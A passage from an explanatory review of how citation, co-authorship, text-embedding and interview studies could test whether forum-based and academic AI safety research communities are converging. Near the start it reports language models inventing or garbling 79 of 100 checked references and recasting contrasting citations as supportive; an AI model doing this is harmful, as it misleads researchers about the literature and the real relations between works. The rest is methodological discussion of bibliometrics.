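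The effect probably wouldn't be the same in both directions. The models tended to choose older papers than people did, and most of them chose much more highly cited ones, particularly to support a claim. In interpretability, this would favour the older NLP literature over forum posts, which are newer and have few recorded citations. A mechanistic researcher who asked a model to draft her related work section could end up citing the 2018 papers that Belinkov accused others of ignoring, even if she hadn't read them.

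Relations might also look friendlier than they are. The models turned 12.5% to 31.1% of contrasting sentences into supporting ones. A study that used tone to adjust for hostile citations would then find less hostility, even if the authors' opinions hadn't changed.

In these tests, models chose every reference and nobody checked their choices, while most authors presumably keep more control. The distances cover only the 26.5% of human citations for which the network contained a chain between authors. People with few publications were often missing, which would include many forum authors. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 with live web search and found its tone almost unchanged, but they don't report distances for that test. Search could matter more for forum work than for most other work, because it can find a LessWrong post that has no DOI and isn't in any citation database.

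Some of the models' references don't exist. Liu and colleagues checked 100 of the GPT-5.1 titles they couldn't match, and 79 were invented or garbled versions of real works. A citation study should therefore confirm that each cited work is real before counting it. For comparison, it should also track citations between two communities with no particular reason to merge, such as robotics and machine translation. If those citations rise as fast as citations between forum authors and academics, writing tools are a likelier cause than merging.

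## Checking the counts against texts and interviews

Co-authorship and citations show only part of the contact between researchers. The wording of their texts and what they say about the field in interviews give separate evidence on whether the two groups are merging. Existing text and interview studies either leave out the forums or treat forum authors and academics as one community, so they help more with designing such a check than with answering the question.

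### Similar wording

A *text embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a document, like those behind Kirchner and colleagues' 2022 map. Researchers usually compare two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the similarity. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

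Two documents get similar embeddings if they discuss similar things in similar language, whether or not their authors have read each other. The 2020 and 2022 papers on activation patching would probably have similar embeddings, for example, even though mechanistic researchers had overlooked the earlier ones.

Style also affects a text's embedding. If a forum author cuts the jokes from a post and adds an abstract so that arXiv will accept it, its embedding may move closer to those of academic papers even though the argument stays the same.

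### Testing embeddings against citations

*Topic Is Not Agenda* (Yoo, 2026) measured how often papers with similar embeddings also belong to the same citation community. It covers 3.58 million papers in eight sciences, all from indexed journals or leading conferences, so it includes no forum posts.

Few of these papers cited one another directly, so Yoo added ties based on bibliographic coupling (at least three shared references) and co-citation (at least three later works citing both). Yoo weighted each shared-reference tie by the number of shared references divided by √(references in one paper × references in the other), so two papers with 40 references each and 12 in common would get a weight of 0.3. Yoo ignored references that more than 500 of the papers cited.

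An algorithm then divided the network into communities by maximising this score:

score = Σ (weight of ties inside a community − γ × n(n − 1) ÷ 2)

Here n is the number of papers in a community, and the sum runs over all communities. Each pair of papers in a community subtracts γ from the sum, so a higher γ produces smaller, more tightly connected groups. A low γ gave 73,477 communities, which Yoo calls subfields. A second pass within each subfield of at least 200 papers, using a higher γ, brought the total to 328,738 "research agendas".

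Finally, Yoo took 200,000 papers from each science and found every paper's nearest neighbours in that sample, using four embedding models.

| | Same subfield | Same agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest papers, all eight sciences | 45–52% | 15–21% |
| Ten nearest papers, computer science | 54–58% | 23–28% |
| Two random papers, computer science | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| Single nearest paper, all eight sciences | 61–68% | 36–44% |

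The ranges cover the four models. SPECTER2, which was trained on citations, had the lowest average at both levels. In one example, all ten neighbours of a paper on a type of young star were about the same type of star, but only one belonged to the same agenda. The other nine used different instruments and built on different earlier research.

The ten-neighbour figures probably make embeddings look worse than they are. Agendas with more than one paper had 19 on average, and the search covered only 1.6 million of the 3.58 million papers. For a paper in an agenda of 19, the search would therefore include only about eight others from the same agenda, so even a perfect embedding could not fill all ten places with them. The single nearest paper is a fairer test, and more than half the time it still came from another agenda.

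A mismatch can occur even when the embedding is right, because Yoo's agendas come from citations. Two communities that study the same question but cite different work would count as two agendas. This may well have been true of mechanistic and academic interpretability in 2022. If so, the embedding would correctly show that they shared a subject, even though the citations correctly showed a lack of contact between them.

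A study of merging could use this difference by finding the academic papers most similar to each forum post, recording how often the post and paper share several references, and doing the same for pairs of academic papers that are equally similar and equally old. If 40% of the academic pairs shared references but only 10% of the mixed pairs did, the two communities would be working on similar problems separately. If they then merged, the gap should shrink over the following years. Comparing equally similar texts also controls for much of the difference in subject matter between the communities.

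### A map of peer-reviewed safety research

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a simpler kind of text analysis to map academic safety research. In November 2023 they searched two large publication indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, and found 2,666 papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 117 more by following references from 11 influential works, then read through the results and kept 383.

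Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's map shows terms instead of papers, with a line between any two terms that occur in the same title or abstract. The largest of its four clusters contains terms about people and society, such as trust and accountability. The others cover reinforcement learning under safety constraints, classification with noisy data, and attacks on neural networks. They also sorted the papers into eight types of risk. Noise and outliers in data were the most common type, and undesirable behaviour was the rarest. Their examples of undesirable behaviour are close to the forum's interests: agents that accept correction from people, and agents that can rewrite their own code.

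They conclude that safety research extends an older engineering tradition, and that defining it by the threat of human extinction excludes many people who work on it. If they are right, much of academic safety research would exist without the forum, as in parallel growth. But their search terms favour this conclusion, because one of them, "robust", is a standard word in research on noisy data. They also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they acknowledge are central to some safety communities, so they cover only the academic side. Their results show that few forum-style papers had reached peer-reviewed indexes by 2023, but not how far apart forum authors and academics are.

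### Safety papers that read more like ethics papers

The same two researchers compared safety with ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. The first version covered 3,550 papers, of which 1,770 were ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 were safety papers. Of the safety papers, 383 came from the earlier review and 1,397 from the websites of safety organisations and individual researchers. A later version has five more papers. The two researchers excluded blog posts, which usually lack useful metadata, so forum authors appear only through their papers, as part of the safety group.

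They computed an embedding from each paper's title and abstract, then averaged the cosine similarity of every pair of safety and ethics papers from the same year. This average rose over time. To find out which field was moving, they also compared each paper with the average embedding of the other field. Safety papers were getting closer to the ethics average, but ethics papers were not moving towards the safety average in the same way.

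Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggest that the two fields may be converging, but also that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. There are at least two other possible causes. Both fields turned to language models, so a paper on biased chatbots and one on deceptive chatbots now share much of their vocabulary. The sources of the safety papers also changed, because the earlier review stopped in November 2023 and all later papers came from organisations' websites. Some of those organisations specialise in governance, and governance papers use language closer to that of ethics papers than studies of noisy data do.

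In the later version, they moved this analysis to the supplement and used a language model to classify how each paper dealt with the other field. It labelled 95.4% of the papers "disengaged". Of the other 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but pursued a separate agenda ("compartmentalized coexistence"), 59 looked for common ground while addressing disagreements ("critical bridging"), and 32 mainly tried to discredit the other side ("radical confrontation"). Of those 32, 26 were ethics papers. On a sample of 272 papers, the model agreed reasonably well, but far from perfectly, with a human check, with a kappa of 0.68 for how directly a paper engaged with the other field and 0.62 for how far it brought the two together.

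So the texts became more alike while very few papers dealt with the other field at all. This fits Roytburg and Miller's finding that 83% of co-authorship ties stayed within one field. But "disengaged" is a harsh label for many of these papers, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions, and someone who writes about mislabelled training data may simply have no reason to discuss ethics. It would help to know what share of papers would count as disengaged in two fields that have no dispute.

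They also found that ethics papers can attack safety research while covering many of the same subjects. Disengaged ethics papers drew 17% of their categories of risk and remedy from the safety list. Ethics papers that attacked safety research drew 30%, close to the 33% and 39% for papers that tried to integrate the fields. A paper arguing that fears of human extinction distract from present harms has to discuss extinction. Similarly, if academics began to criticize forum ideas more often, the two communities could appear to converge in a text comparison.

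### A study of the safety community's culture

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how people concerned with extreme risks from AI produce and spread their ideas. It covers four activities: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

They argue that several overlapping communities have already merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. These communities are interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority) and threats to humanity's survival. In their account, the merged community's research and recruitment reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imagined computer science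 student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends her free time reading safety papers that forum users have posted.

Ahmed and colleagues describe academic research groups receiving sizable donations and community members working across industry, academia and policy organisations. By their account, a professor who shares the community's aims therefore already belongs to it, even if she has never posted on LessWrong. Their study describes the division between this community and its critics, many of them in AI ethics, which is different from the division between forum-based and academic authors.

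Transformer describes a safety community that built its own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and so avoided academia's problems but perhaps missed some of its strengths. The two accounts are compatible, because a community can have members in many universities and still rely on its own forums, prizes and career advice to decide which questions matter. Counting university affiliations would make such a community look more academic than it is.

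The study appeared in a critical special issue of *First Monday*. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors believe that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. The forums and prizes exist regardless of that view, but whether they form a single community is a matter of interpretation, and people inside it might draw the boundaries differently.

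Nobody in the community appears to have published a reply to the paper's argument. Someone shared the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where the post drew three comments. One reader found the large blocks of text hard to get through and couldn't identify the main point, the person who shared it explained that someone else had written the paper, and the third comment was about formatting abstracts. A citation count that included links in posts would still include this post as a forum citation of academic work.

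### Advice, money and disagreement

Interviews can uncover ties that don't appear in bylines or reference lists, but only if interviewers ask about them. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) spoke to safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how people might prevent an AI catastrophe, which research would help most, and what mistakes the safety community had made. Participants were to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to other people's opinions. That is a good way to collect independent views, but researchers studying merging need to know whose opinions people defer to. They would ask each participant who had read their drafts, whose advice had changed a project, and whether that person began on the forums or in a university. They would also have to keep the questions the same from year to year, whereas this interviewer changed them along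 the way.

The dispute over interpretability shows what researchers could learn from such questions. In a co-authorship network, Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper adds only a link between the two of them, and a citation count records its references to mechanistic papers, some of them critical. From those numbers, the two sides seem to have had no direct contact, but Saphra and Wiegreffe had discussed the paper with Nanda and Olah. Acknowledgments might mention the conversation, but only an interview could establish whether it changed the paper.

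Counts can also miss ties through shared funding. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to organisations, research projects and individuals in and around the safety community. It dissolved after his company, FTX, went bankrupt. If a forum author and a university group had both depended on its grants, both might have published less in 2023. No line would join them in either network, but someone comparing the two communities' output could mistake the common dip for a sign that the communities were converging.

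Co-authorship can also hide disagreement about why the work matters. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) has about 40 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, who has warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argued a year after the paper appeared that extinction shouldn't define the field. In the network, their tie counts as much as one between two people who have worked together on a shared research agenda for years.
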